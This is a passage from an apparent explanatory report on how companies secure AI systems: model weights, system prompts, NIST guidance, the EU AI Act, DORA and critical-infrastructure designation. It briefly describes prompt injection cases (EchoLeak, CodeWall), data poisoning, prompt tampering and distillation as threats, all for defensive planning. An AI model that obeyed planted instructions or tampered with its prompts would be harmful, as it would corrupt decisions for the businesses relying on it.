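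The formula gives the loss from one attack but not how likely an attack is. If the assistant has one outage a year, silent corruption causes the larger expected loss only if it happens more than once every 15 years. Nobody has good data on how often it happens, for the same reasons that insurance claims and web counts are hard to interpret. The estimate is more useful for choosing between defences than for predicting losses. By this estimate, for example, finding an attack in 10 days instead of 90 would save $80,000.

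### A rented model is replaceable, but the permissions are not

Some companies may object that a model they rent is no more a critical asset than the electricity they buy. This is largely right for a company like the pump company, so its data and permissions deserve most of the attention. An intruder who can approve payments through the assistant does the same damage whichever model is running.

US House Republicans are taking a similar approach to the government's own systems. The AI INSIGHT Act, a bill they introduced in November 2026, would let federal agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit each one to the access its job requires, monitor it and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. These measures all apply to the agent's access and don't require a particular model.

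Companies should still find out how easily they can replace their model before they rely on being able to. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* reports that in June and July 2026 developers had to withdraw some new frontier models for national security reasons. A company that had just built a service on one of them would have had to switch quickly. It could change the model's name in a settings file in a minute, but checking that the new model handles refusals, tools and ranking rules properly could take weeks.

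### When a company holds its own weights

The objection does not hold for a developer whose weights are its main product. In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five security levels for protecting weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, while level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND was concerned with the theft of the most advanced models, so the upper levels would be far too expensive for most businesses.

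For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible projects by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep a model's weights sealed off while the model runs, came fourth. Without it, a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which gives an intruder a chance to copy them. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth.

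The experts' ranking by cost-effectiveness is more relevant to ordinary companies. It puts a shared library of security guidance first, then specifications for tests in which specialists imitate attackers, then playbooks for responding to incidents. Some of these recommendations would help the people who made them, since several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

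A company that fine-tunes a model is in between. If the pump company trained an open model on past bids, the base model would be public, but the new weights might reveal what the bidders had offered. The company should protect those weights at least as carefully as the bids. Even perfect protection for the weights would not prevent distillation, because a competitor needs only the model's answers to train a similar model.

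### Do existing controls already cover this?

Some companies' security teams will reasonably ask why AI needs anything new, and NIST's draft gives them some support. In the part about securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues often write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. They say this about inventories of software and of suppliers' services, and add that AI does not change the method for listing suppliers.

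Other entries are harder to fit into existing practice. Megas and colleagues expect companies to need new classifications when they rank AI systems by importance, because training data affects how these systems work in a way that has no close parallel in other software. They give top priority to recording where data came from and how it has changed, since a modified dataset could be a sign of poisoning. They also recommend separating AI tools' network traffic from that of people and other programs.

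Existing controls therefore seem to cover accounts, servers and suppliers well, but not data and inputs. They could have kept CodeWall's agent out of Lilli, but they could not have stopped the EchoLeak email from reaching Copilot.

The guidance is voluntary and unfinished. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during the year. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the name follows President Trump's 29 September order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies.

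On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, this time focusing on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. Its draft guidance on securing AI data centres divides responsibility among the operator, the tenants and the model owners. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that NIST's voluntary publications often end up in contracts and in regulators' expectations, so companies may eventually have to follow them.

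### Paperwork and delay

A register can also grow without making anything safer. A company might spend months recording owners and risk scores for 200 AI tools while an old access key stays active. An SC Media commentary that favours stronger protection for AI warns against a "compliance ceiling", where organisations do what a rule requires and then stop. It recommends flexible targets based on results, and more preparation for recovery.

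A company can guard against this by keeping the list short and measuring what its controls achieve. Detection time is the obvious measure, since it determined the pump company's estimate. An authorised employee could add a harmless but odd sentence to a test copy of the system prompt and time how long someone takes to notice. If nobody has noticed after a month, the paperwork is providing little protection. The company could run a similar test with a fake supplier file to time how long staff take to restore the approved version.

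Protection also slows people down, and sometimes costs more than it saves. Suppose the pump company has a buyer recheck two randomly chosen rankings each day. If each check takes an hour and her time costs $50 an hour, the checks cost $25,000 over 250 working days. If 5% of rankings are corrupt and she recognises every corrupt ranking she checks, she has a 9.75% chance of finding the attack each day, and will find it in about 10 working days on average.

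The rechecks save about $80,000 per attack, so they pay for themselves only if such attacks happen more often than about once every three years. That seems unlikely for most companies, and in practice a buyer would miss some corrupt rankings. The company would do better to recheck only its largest purchases, where one mistake is expensive. Comparing the live prompt's fingerprint with the approved one costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even if attacks are very rare, although it detects only changes to the prompt.

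Requiring a second approval for prompt changes also takes little effort, but it can delay an urgent correction. If a supplier loses its safety certificate on a Friday evening, the company must be able to remove it from the rankings immediately. The company could let the owner make an emergency change alone, with an automatic alert to a second person who reviews it on Monday.

### Europe's postponed security duties

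The EU's AI Act goes further than NIST by creating legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or filter job applications. The pump company's procurement assistant would probably not qualify.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but does not require them.

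Article 15 does not name prompt injection. Its general duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's outputs could cover it, but a developer might dispute that a persuasive sentence in a document exploits a "vulnerability". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte finds shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those of machine-learning research. Technical standards are supposed to close some of that gap, and delays in preparing them are one reason lawmakers gave for easing the timetable.

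The new dates are in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a lender that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never have to meet Article 15. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

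The same regulation links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that comes under both laws and meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This may spare some manufacturers from proving the same thing twice.

### Banks and their AI suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets binding rules for how financial firms use outside technology suppliers. A bank's contracts with its suppliers must cover matters such as incident reports, business continuity, audits, subcontractors, the return of data and the right to end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also take part in penetration tests that imitate real attackers.

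EU financial supervisors explained on 31 July 2026 how they expect firms to manage risks from frontier AI under these rules. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that their statement places no new legal duties on AI developers. The statement will affect developers indirectly, because banks will ask them harder questions about security and resilience before signing a contract.

DORA lets supervisors designate suppliers as critical to the financial system and examine how they manage risk. The current list has 19 companies, including Deutsche Telekom, and this supervision is partly meant to reduce the danger of relying on so few suppliers, according to ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026). Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably come under direct supervision too, according to Business Quarter's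 *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) describes the same expectation. Neither report describes any AI developer as already designated.

Supervision may also have limited reach. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The UK has a similar scheme, but its Treasury had not named any critical suppliers by early 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*.

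Companies outside finance can copy the useful parts of these contracts. The pump company could ask its provider to report incidents promptly, give notice before changing a model and let the company take its data elsewhere. A small customer may not get all of this from a large provider, but a refusal is still useful information for the impact assessment.

### Critical to a company or critical to a country

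The US debate over whether AI is "critical infrastructure" is separate from a company's decision about which of its own assets are critical. US law reserves the term for systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The pump company's assistant could be critical to the company without coming close to that standard. Even if the government designated AI as critical infrastructure, the company would still have to protect its own prompts and accounts.

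CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has proposed four tests for adding a sector to the national list. Americans for Responsible Innovation summarises them:

- The sector's assets or systems provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would have debilitating effects.
- Existing rules and institutions do not manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

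The group argues that AI qualifies as a critical infrastructure sector, which it defines broadly to include models, data centres, specialised chips and the services that deliver AI to users. It wants the president to designate the sector and CISA to lead on cyberthreats to it, CyberScoop reports. The benefits would include common security standards and a formal way for companies and the government to share warnings.

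A narrower proposal may be easier to justify. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes designating only AI data centres, as the 17th critical sector. They are physical sites that an attack or a power failure can shut down, so the government could more easily define what it was protecting. However, securing the buildings would do little against poisoned data or a planted instruction, because these attacks leave the data centre working normally.

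The third test is probably the most contested, because the government already has an information technology sector and several agencies that deal with AI. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* suggests that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. A separate AI sector could improve coordination, or it could make cloud providers report the same incident to two sets of officials.

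The United States had not designated AI as critical infrastructure when SC Media's commentary appeared in September 2026, and the bills lawmakers have introduced since then take smaller steps. The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing role as lead agency for information technology. Another House bill would have NIST develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill sets no deadline for developing the standards, but would give NIST a year to publish them after they are developed.
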